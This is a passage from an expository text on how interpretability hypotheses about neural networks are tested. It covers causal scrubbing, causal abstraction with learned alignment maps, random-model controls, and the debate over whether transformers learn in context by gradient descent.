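The same-token heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, all those copies have the same vector, so attending to them has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token. The fifth row uses this fact. It restores less than the fourth row, but the team preferred its more specific claim. The special cases in the last row cover places where the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern, such as after "a" or "an" and after curly quotation marks.

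These tests could have failed, unlike an inspection of a hand-set head. Testing the claim about keys on its own restored 79%, but the complete textbook mechanism accounts for only about a third of what these heads contribute. When the team asked some of the original induction-heads researchers to guess the figure, their answers were roughly right.

The 89% deserves less weight than the 35%, because the team used the scores to decide how to revise the hypothesis. Serious overfitting still seems unlikely, since the team made only a handful of revisions and based each on something visible in the attention patterns. Testing the final hypothesis unchanged on a second model, trained from a different random initialization, would show how much of it is specific to the first model.

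Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood authors, later said that the project's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these results led the group to abandon the field a few months later. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Someone replied that a published account of how a tiny network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a similar test.

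### False hypotheses that pass

A low score is strong evidence against a hypothesis, because it means that swaps damaged the behaviour when, under the hypothesis, they should have left it intact. A high score is weaker evidence in favour, because a false hypothesis can still correctly predict the effects of swaps, as several known cases show.

The simplest problem is vagueness. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small hand-made computations where the right explanation is known, which is the non-circular use of built systems described earlier. If part of a network sorts lists, the hypothesis "this part sorts" scores perfectly whichever sorting method the part uses, so a reader who assumes a particular method can't tell from the score whether that assumption is right. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and can fail more easily, so a score means little unless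 we know how detailed the hypothesis was. In Redwood's tests on a small transformer that judges whether parentheses balance, hypotheses describing some of the heads in detail recovered 88% or 84%, while one combining all the detail recovered 72%.

More worryingly, errors can cancel. In one example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a computation should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. A false hypothesis treats that number as irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random. Half the time nothing changes and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which corrects the answer, and a quarter of the time −1 becomes 1, which raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Looking at the error on each input separately would expose the false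 hypothesis. Cancellation is more likely when the network is bad at the task, because a swap can't improve an answer that is already correct.

Redwood Research describes two further ways for errors to hide:

- **Omitted brakes.** Some parts of a network may hold back a rule of thumb in cases where it would mislead. If the test data contain only cases where the rule works, these parts do nothing but harm, and a hypothesis that ignores them makes the rule look more successful than it is. That gain can conceal the absence of some other part that helps.
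- **Broken correlations.** Suppose two sources of noise always take the same value and each has a variance of 1. Their sum has a variance of 4. If the hypothesis lets the algorithm resample them separately, the variance falls to 2, and the scrubbed network may do better than the real one.

Scrubbing also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. If every rare first name in the test text is also capitalised, a detector of capitals passes the test as a detector of rare names.

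Even with these failures, a hypothesis is not certain to pass, as it is when researchers inspect a model they set by hand. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also tested the method's power to detect wrong hypotheses, using a computation that adds four digits in a fixed order and 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct hypothesis gave a loss of 0, shuffled answers gave 68.2, and the loss rose as more of the order was wrong. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whatever true detail would change a hypothesis's score the most, so that the adversary can exploit any convenient omission.

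### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing tests whether behaviour survives the swaps that a hypothesis permits, whereas the interchange interventions introduced earlier are swaps that should change the answer. The theory behind interchange interventions is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for explanations that are simpler than a network but faithful to it. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network's activations.

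In a standard test task, the network sees four objects and must answer "yes" if "the first two are the same" and "the last two are the same" are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise. One candidate algorithm works out the two comparisons separately and then compares the results. For the objects P, P, Q, R, the left comparison is true and the right one is false, so the correct answer is "no". In a second input, the left pair is S, T, so the left comparison is false. Copying that value into the first run makes both comparisons false and changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". If the network also switches to "yes" when a researcher copies over the activations thought to hold the left comparison, the hypothesis's prediction was correct. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. For a yes-or-no task with balanced answers,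 guessing would give about 50%.

The difficulty is knowing which activations match. A value may be spread over many neurons, and according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers who test the wrong alignment may miss causal structure that is really there. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns the alignment. (Researchers can also train the network itself to pass the interchange test, but that builds the algorithm in.)

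The search uses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations h in new coordinates. The researcher applies φ to the activations from both inputs, swaps the block of coordinates assigned to "left comparison", and applies the inverse of φ. The network then continues from the resulting activations. Gradient descent adjusts φ so that the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on new swaps.

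### When the map supplies the structure

This procedure leaves the network's weights unchanged but trains the map on the algorithm's answers, so the hypothesis shapes the tool used to test it. Whether that makes the test circular depends on how much the map can compute by itself.

In the original method φ is a rotation, which can only mix activations linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

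- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some setting of its activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough for its parts to line up with the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because a layer that gives every input its own activations has lost no information about the input. A sufficiently powerful map can identify the input, calculate the value the algorithm would have at that point, and store it in the assigned block. After a swap, the inverse map can select activations that the remaining layers turn into the answer the algorithm requires. Because the map computes the algorithm's values, the network only has to give each input distinct activations and be able to produce each output. Sutter and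 colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

Their experiments show that people often can. On the four-object task, they studied a three-layer network. With linear maps, the third layer matched the two-comparison algorithm much less well than the earlier layers did, which would normally suggest where the network makes its comparisons. With a ten-layer neural network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

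The results on language models were starker. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver was the first or the second person named, and chooses the other person. Sutter and colleagues used the openly available Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps achieved perfect interchange accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. With an eight-layer map, the largest model's interchange accuracy was nearly perfect from the start of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

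P(E | not H) is close to 1 for the eight-layer map, so a perfect score with it is almost no evidence for the hypothesis. Linear maps on the same model approached a perfect score only late in training, roughly as the model learned the task, so their scores are still informative. But even flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. On the four-object task, an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too small, since the information appeared to be present.

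Restricting φ to rotations limits the circularity but requires assuming that the network stores the relevant values linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. A failure with linear maps may mean that the mechanism is absent or that the assumption is wrong, while a success with powerful maps may come from the map rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. Interpretability researchers had the same argument about probes, small models that learn to read a feature from activations, and never settled it.

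### Waking a dormant pathway

A linear map can also give misleading results. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in subspace patching, which swaps activations only along one chosen direction. The swap can change the output as predicted, but do so by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose a network copies a number x to its output. Its three units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit records x but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

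For an input of 3 the units hold (3, 0, 3), and for an input of 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). A researcher takes the direction that mixes the first two units equally and patches it from the second run into the first. The difference between the runs is (2, 0, 2), and its component along that direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding this component to the first run gives (4, 1, 3), so the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch has changed the answer from 3 to 5, as if it had carried over all of x, but it has not changed the third unit, the only one that normally carries x to the output. A search for the direction with the best interchange accuracy could select this direction.

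Patching the units separately exposes the problem. Replacing the first unit alone leaves the output at 3, and so does replacing the second, which is 0 in both runs. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its patches. The two groups dispute how often this happens, but the example still shows that an intervention can produce the predicted answer by a route the network never takes on its own. A claim about what the network uses therefore needs evidence about that route as well.

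### Random networks as controls

Running the same tool on a network with random weights shows how much of a result comes from the tool and the data. Vilas and colleagues recommended comparisons with untrained models, and the results for powerful alignment maps show how badly such a comparison can undermine an interpretability claim.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often ask a language model to describe each feature, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims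 to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a warning that a metric may validate structure no different from a random baseline.

Part of the explanation is probably that text is itself highly structured. A transformer with random weights still gives the word "Tuesday" different activations from the word "river", so a feature that responds to days of the week can appear without any learning. Such a feature is real and its description may be accurate, but it is poor evidence about what training produced.

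Passing this control doesn't establish the hypothesis, because a trained network could also score higher than a random one if it had learned a rival mechanism. To rule that out, researchers need to compare the hypothesis with rival mechanisms, which Vilas and colleagues also recommended.

### Saying what has to be true

Each of these failures involves an unstated condition. A patching result supports a claim about what the model uses only if the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. An alignment result supports such a claim only if the map doesn't itself perform the computation attributed to the model. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions, which must hold for the evidence to single out the causal claim. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers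 should list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

They audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions behind it, three partially separated the two, and two kept them separate. Those last two, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly critiques of existing methods.

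In a larger audit of 30 papers, two independent coders also found no dedicated sections. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the papers, which is not much better than chance given how often they used each label (Cohen's kappa was 0.26). The smaller, ten-paper audit is more informative, although a single person coded it and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately. It supports a modest complaint that authors often leave their assumptions for the reader to reconstruct, but it doesn't show how often those assumptions are false.

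Sparse autoencoders show why disclosing assumptions would help. Attributing behaviour to individual features assumes that the dictionary contains the model's own basic units. Stating that assumption would have shown the need to compare dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model. Lin and Liu point to work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who made this comparison. About a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one, and some of the larger dictionary's features were combinations of features from the smaller one.

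Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity a study estimates, the interventions it covers, and the explanations its evidence can't tell apart. By their standard, an ablation that disrupts a behaviour supports a claim about that ablation's effect on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour could be located. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between the sorting methods that a hypothesis about sorting leaves open.

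The choice of interventions affects the score even when everyone agrees on the algorithm. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that interchange accuracy is an average over whatever inputs and swaps the researcher samples. If each internal variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, the score measures accuracy under mild disturbances. At 50%, the disturbances are much more severe, and the same explanation may score differently. The average also has a sampling error. Under a standard bound, it takes 738 randomly sampled swaps, a number fixed in advance, to estimate the true accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Researchers who check as they go and stop when the score looks good need wider intervals, which Asiaee also supplies. These intervals account for chance, but they can't reveal that an alignment map has supplied the structure, so even a perfect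 score on a random network can be statistically sound.

### Causal relevance and causal role

An intervention can meet all these conditions without showing what the part does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, the operation it performs. In their example from biology, a zebra finch's singing fails at once when researchers suddenly silence one region of its brain, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden failure came largely from disruption to downstream circuits, so it made the region's own contribution look larger than it was.

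In language models, ablating an attention head can instead understate its importance, because later parts sometimes compensate for the loss. The amount of compensation varies from one input to another. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part supposedly performs, then using it to predict where an effect should appear, which quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

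In the earlier example of the previous-token head, ablating the head tests only its relevance, because the prediction would also suffer if the head supplied some general signal that later heads need. Copying the head's outputs from the run on C B A D A into the run on A B C D A tests its role. If the head records the preceding token, the later head's attention should move from the second position to the fourth, while the vectors it copies from each position stay almost the same. We would have no reason to expect that shift if the previous-token head supplied only a general signal.

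## Writing the mechanism into the weights

Researchers need a precise hypothesis about what part of a network does before they can test it. One way to make a hypothesis precise is to write the mechanism into the weights by hand. This doesn't show that ordinary networks work the same way, but it specifies what each matrix would have to contain, and researchers can compare trained networks with that specification.

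The most disputed example is the claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The transformer's own weights don't change during in-context learning, so the claim is that its activations carry out the same arithmetic on a much smaller model, with the examples in the prompt as training data.

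### One attention layer as one training step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, set the weights of a single attention layer so that it does this for linear regression. The prompt contains N examples, each an input vector xᵢ with its target yᵢ, followed by a test input whose target the model must predict. The small model is y = Wx, with starting weights W₀. Its loss is half the mean squared error on the examples, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

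ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The attention layer is standard except that it leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns scores into weights that sum to one. Each token holds an input and its target together, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The layer updates token j by

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ (W_V eᵢ)(W_K eᵢ)ᵀ(W_Q eⱼ)

where the sum runs over the examples and leaves out the test token. The construction sets the matrices as follows (I is the identity matrix, and semicolons separate rows):

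- W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0], so keys and queries keep the input and drop the target.
- W_V = [0 0; W₀ −I], so each value is W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, the small model's error on that example.
- P = (η/N) I, which averages over the examples and applies the learning rate.

With these matrices, the layer leaves xⱼ unchanged and adds (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢᵀxⱼ) to the target, which equals −ΔW xⱼ. If the test token starts with −W₀x in its target slot, it ends with −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Flipping the sign gives the small model's prediction after one training step.

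The match works because the gradient of a squared error is a sum over examples of error times input. Applying that sum to a new input multiplies each error by the dot product of two inputs. Linear attention also adds up values weighted by dot products, so the errors can serve as the values and the inputs as the keys and queries.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the test input is 3, W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2. Gradient descent gives ΔW = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. In the attention layer, the values are −2 and −4, and the test input's dot products with the keys are 3 and 6. The weighted sum is −30, which P scales to −3, and flipping the sign gives 3 again. The right answer is 6, because each target is twice its input. The layer has also changed the examples' targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the small model's remaining errors. A second identical layer therefore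 takes a second step and raises the prediction to 4.5.

### What a trained layer converges to

The construction proves that weights implementing the mechanism exist for this task. To test whether training would produce the same mechanism, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer. Each training prompt contained ten examples of a new random linear function with ten-dimensional inputs.

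The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate. Once the researchers corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, its weight matrices looked like the hand-set ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that performed just as well. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse at the same rate on inputs larger than those in training. Shared failures like this are very good evidence that the layer implements gradient descent.

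Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved why it does. They considered a single linear attention layer, inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution and randomly drawn linear functions. The weights that minimize the training loss then carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions. If the inputs have variance λᵢ in direction i, the optimal multiplier for that direction is

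1 / [ ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ ]

where n is the number of examples. Directions in which the inputs vary little get larger steps. The second term makes the layer more cautious when examples are few. With ten dimensions of variance 1, the multiplier is 0.48 for ten examples and 0.99 for a thousand. When the variance is the same in every direction, the solution is von Oswald and colleagues' construction up to scaling. The theorem describes the best weights and doesn't show that training reaches them, but Ahn and colleagues cite a proof by Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues that it does.

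The theorem also weakens the experiment as evidence about language models. If gradient descent is the best that one linear attention layer can do on random regression problems, a well-trained layer will learn it whether or not any language model does anything similar. The likelihood ratio of the one-layer result for the claim about language models is therefore close to 1. The researchers didn't set the trained layer's weights, but they chose an architecture, a token format and a task that together made any other result unlikely.

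### Deeper networks and other answers

The match becomes looser with more layers. Transformers with K linear attention layers generally did better than K steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ described them well. Between steps, GD++ also transforms the inputs to make the regression problem easier, with a strength set by a parameter γ. For a five-layer transformer, the researchers fitted a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all, which makes the agreement less impressive than agreement with a single step. Averaging the five-layer weights with the construction's reduced accuracy, and transformers with softmax attention matched less well than linear ones.

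Some of the theory for deeper networks comes close to assuming its conclusion. For several results, Ahn and colleagues restrict every layer to a particular pattern of zeros, and their first lemma shows that any network with that pattern performs preconditioned gradient descent. The best network under this restriction must therefore be a gradient method, and the theorems only determine which one. A further result is more informative because it uses a looser restriction. Under it, there is a point where the training loss has zero gradient, and for inputs with equal variance in all directions, the network at that point implements GD++. This gives GD++ some support beyond the fitted parameters, though such a point needn't be the best solution.

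Small changes to the task can produce a different algorithm, and even a network trained to imitate one algorithm can learn another. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, for one way of training a transformer to predict the next vector in a sequence, the trained model does not implement a step of gradient descent on the natural loss. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), the training signal came from a teacher that used ordinary gradient descent, but the transformer learned normalized gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before taking the step.

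A small network can also skip the steps entirely. For a straight line through points, a formula gives the best prediction at a new input u directly:

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are averages, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the targets. Linear attention can multiply and add but can't divide. This is one reason researchers expected gradient descent, which approximates the division by repeated small corrections. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, pointed out that layer normalization divides a vector by its standard deviation. Hagiwara set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that this standard deviation is proportional to V, and the network computes the formula almost exactly.

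Hagiwara then trained ten networks of the same size and checked whether the reciprocal of that standard deviation tracked 1/V. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two runs. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51, so it probably solved the problem another way. Training sometimes found the hand-set solution here, but the conditions favoured it, because the training target was the formula's own answer and a penalty on the input and output weights encouraged a compact solution.

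In a companion experiment, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) found that a trained two-layer transformer had about the same error as four steps of gradient descent at a well-chosen learning rate. But the known construction needs three layers for two steps, so the network seems too simple to run four. If the researchers had compared only the errors, they would have concluded that the network runs an algorithm it probably can't carry out.

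### Do pretrained language models do it?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the debate had conflated two hypotheses. The first is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any weights that come from ordinary pretraining and for any well-defined task. The second is that, for a given task, some weights exist for which the equivalence holds. The constructions support only the second. Training on random regression problems doesn't establish the first either, because language models learn from text rather than from long lists of inputs and targets from a single family of functions.

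Shen and colleagues then looked for the construction's features in LLaMa-7B, an openly available language model whose token vectors have 4,096 dimensions. If inputs and targets each had 4,096 dimensions, the construction's W_K would have 8,192 rows and columns, with 4,096 ones and zeros everywhere else. More than 99.99% of the entries in W_K and about 75% of those in W_V would be zero. LLaMa's matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

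This objection is weaker than the figure suggests. As von Oswald and colleagues note, only the products of the matrices have to match the construction, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. If the network stored inputs and targets along rotated directions, the construction's zero entries would become nonzero, but every prediction would stay the same. There is little reason to expect a trained model's computations to line up with the axes that are most convenient on paper, so dense matrices don't rule the mechanism out. The comparison does show that looking for the construction's zeros won't reveal it in a language model.

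They also object that P contains the factor 1/N, whose correct value depends on the number of examples in the prompt, whereas a trained model's weights are fixed. Softmax attention might get around this, because its attention weights sum to one however many examples there are, but the construction would then differ from the one von Oswald and colleagues wrote down.

The order test is better because it compares behaviour. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples with gradient descent and with two variants, one that processes examples one at a time and one that uses small batches. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order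 than any of the three fine-tuning methods.

This result rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but an approximate equivalence might still hold. Tokens in a language model can't attend to later ones. If such a model stacked several of von Oswald and colleagues' layers, the first layer would correct each example's target using only the examples before it, and the later steps would generally depend on order. The comparison with the sequential variants is also less direct than it looks, because fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes over the data and became less sensitive to order as it went on, while LLaMa-7B has 32 layers and could take about 32 steps if each layer took one.

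Shen and colleagues also compared the model's outputs after fine-tuning with its outputs when the examples were in the prompt. The outputs differed clearly in accuracy and in which tokens were likely. However, fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, whereas in von Oswald and colleagues' account the model being trained is a small one represented in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, and found similar gaps. They acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible sub-model, and that their first hypothesis may be too strong because it covers every pretrained model and every task.

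### A control with untrained models

Some earlier evidence seemed to favour the stronger claim. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Damai Dai and colleagues, 2023) reported that examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on the same examples push a pretrained model's activations in similar directions. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison using an untrained transformer as a control, since it has no in-context learning to explain.

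On the corrected measure of similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 over five tasks. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention, the trained model did somewhat better, averaging about 0.22 against the untrained model's 0.15.

The original measure inflated the similarity scores because it rescaled the activations to a standard length before subtracting the starting point, so the starting point didn't cancel out. Deutch and colleagues show that if the prompt and the fine-tuning each added unrelated random noise of a suitable size, the score would still be 0.25.

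Deutch and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that ordinary fine-tuning is the right comparison. When a prompt changes the activations in one layer, the change depends only on that layer and earlier ones. A gradient for the same layer also depends on later layers, because it is computed backwards from the final error. A version of gradient descent that updates each layer without using later ones matched in-context learning better, raising the average on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17 over six tasks, which is still low. They conclude that there is little evidence for the strong claim about fine-tuning, but that a weaker correspondence remains possible.

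### Where the question stands

*Learning without training* (2025) still describes gradient descent as a prominent explanation of in-context learning. Models are also still sensitive to the order of examples. *Order Matters* (2025) found that reordering the examples in a prompt affected results nearly as much as choosing different ones. Larger models were generally a little more stable. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, was the most sensitive of those tested.

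The more useful change is to ask which of several algorithms a model uses, without assuming that there is only one. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this for pretrained models predicting sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. The study compared 12 language models with a range of known methods across 75 versions of the task. No single method matched the language models throughout, but three families of methods came close enough to remain candidates.

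Dai and colleagues then wrote transformer constructions for all three families, including one that runs gradient descent on features of the recent symbols. Since a transformer can implement any of the three, the constructions couldn't show which the pretrained models use. To find out, the researchers searched the models' activations for signals corresponding to each candidate and intervened on those signals. The models relied on different representations for different versions of the task. Some information that a probe could read from early layers had no influence on the prediction because later computation bypassed it.

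This evidence suggests that pretrained models have no single in-context learning algorithm. A small linear transformer trained on regression uses gradient descent to learn in context. A language model may use something similar on some tasks, but nobody has shown that it does so in general, and in-context learning is not exactly equivalent to gradient descent, at least in LLaMa-7B.

### How possibly and how actually

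The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes between how-possibly and how-actually models of a mechanism. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually model describes the ones that do. A network with hand-set weights is a how-possibly model that can be run. Running it shows that the proposed steps are complete and consistent, which a verbal description can't guarantee, but it doesn't show that the system being explained uses those steps.

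Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* how far a hand-written mechanism can differ from a learned one. They set the weights of BERT, an early transformer language model, by hand so that it solved simple logic puzzles by applying rules to known facts one step at a time. It answered every puzzle of up to ten steps correctly. They then trained an ordinary BERT on puzzles made by choosing rules at random and computing the answers. It scored 95.5% on the hardest puzzles of this kind, which took six steps, but only 57.3% on six-step puzzles made by choosing the answers first and then finding rules to fit them.

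The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so the trained model hadn't learned them. It had picked up statistical clues, such as the fact that a statement is more likely to be provable when the puzzle contains more rules. The mechanism was well within BERT's capacity, but training found these clues instead, and they worked on the training distribution. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states the general point that "expressivity does not generally imply learnability".

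A how-possibly model can still teach us something when it behaves differently from the natural system. The standard example in biology is the repressilator, a synthetic gene circuit that Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in 2000. Its three genes form a ring, and each makes a protein that switches off the next. When the first gene is active, it silences the second, which frees the third to silence the first, and the cycle continues. A fluorescent protein made the cells brighten and dim with the cycle.

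Many cells with the circuit brightened and dimmed with a period of roughly two and a half hours, which showed that a ring of repressing genes can act as a clock in a living cell. But only around 40% of the cells visibly oscillated, and the timing varied widely, even between cells that had just divided from each other. Natural circadian clocks, which follow the daily cycle, are made of similar molecules but keep accurate time.

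The philosophers Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers argue that this mismatch was one of the most productive things about the repressilator. It drew biologists' attention to random fluctuations in gene activity and to what else keeps natural clocks regular, such as additional feedback loops. Biologists therefore learned about natural clocks from how the repressilator fell short of them, without showing that the two work the same way.

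The gradient-descent construction was informative in a similar way. Researchers arrived at GD++ while trying to explain why trained transformers did better than plain gradient descent. But Elowitz and Leibler put their circuit into living cells that they didn't fully control, so the circuit itself could behave in ways they didn't expect. The behaviour of a hand-set attention layer on regression follows from algebra, so surprises appear only when somebody compares the layer with a trained one.

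In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), Owen Dugan and colleagues hand-code MLPs that store facts by mapping each subject to the right answer. The number of facts these MLPs can hold increases with their size in the same way as in trained networks, but it is lower by a roughly constant factor.

The shared growth rate is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. A network can't store more information than its parameters can hold, so any efficient scheme will have a capacity roughly proportional to the network's size. The shortfall is a better clue, though trained networks may either use the same scheme and tune it more finely or use a different one. A researcher could begin to separate these possibilities by comparing which facts each network loses first when overloaded.

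### Starting training from the mechanism

A researcher can initialize a model with hand-set weights, train it as usual, and check whether the mechanism survives. Compilers such as Tracr can translate a program into initial weights for a transformer.

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, ran this test on graph neural networks, which pass information between the nodes of a graph. They compiled two standard algorithms into the weights: breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, and Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths. The compiled networks were perfectly accurate, but after further training, average accuracy fell to 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other. Accuracy varied widely with the order of the training data, and in some runs it stayed at or near its original level. They also report that Zhang and colleagues' compiled logic solution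 drifted away from the right answer under further training.

Networks that learned breadth-first search from random weights reached high accuracy, averaging close to 99% in one setting, but their attention patterns departed from the compiled ones after the first few steps. This could mean that training prefers a different algorithm, but the compiled solutions also sat at sharper minima than the learned ones, so a small change in the weights raised the loss more. Training on small random batches constantly perturbs the weights and can easily move them out of a sharp minimum. The drift from the compiled solution may therefore be due more to how the compiler encoded the algorithm, with single numbers carrying critical information, than to the algorithm itself.

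### Transplants from trained models

The starting mechanism can also be transplanted from a model that learned it, which removes the worry that a human wrote it in an unnatural way. The grafted induction circuit in *What Survives the Reset* was such a transplant, and Tianyi Zhou and colleagues also used one in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024).

A Fourier feature represents a number by its position in a repeating cycle. For a cycle of length T, the number n becomes the pair cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). A cycle of length 2 records whether the number is odd or even, a cycle of length 10 records its last digit, and very long cycles record its approximate size. To add 137 and 246, a network could use the long cycles to place the answer near 380 and the cycle of length 10 to work out that it ends in 3.

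Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained model fine-tuned on addition used features with both long and short cycles. Its MLP layers mostly approximated the size of the answer, and its attention layers mostly handled the short cycles. Models trained on addition from random weights used only the long cycles and were less accurate. The researchers then put a pretrained model's token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, into a model whose other weights were random. With these embeddings, a small model that had averaged about 54% accuracy when trained from scratch reached 100%.

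This is fairly strong evidence that something in the pretrained embeddings makes accurate addition learnable. It is weaker evidence that the Fourier features in particular are responsible, because the transplant carried over everything else in the embeddings too. A stricter experiment would transplant embeddings with the short cycles removed and, separately, artificial embeddings containing only the cycles. The overall case is good because Zhou and colleagues had already found that the pretrained model used these features, so the claim that such models use them doesn't rest on the transplant.

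Training on artificial data first is a less specific kind of transplant. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets, and then on ordinary text. With this "pre-pretraining", a model with a billion parameters reached the same loss on ordinary text with 33% fewer training tokens in total. Languages with nested structure helped more than other formal languages, and more than the same amount of additional ordinary text.

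Hu and colleagues also identified attention heads that had become important during the bracket stage and found that they still mattered for the finished model's grasp of grammar. Later training had reused these heads, which shows that machinery for nested brackets is useful for English grammar. It doesn't show whether a model trained only on English would develop similar heads. To learn that, we would have to look inside such a model.

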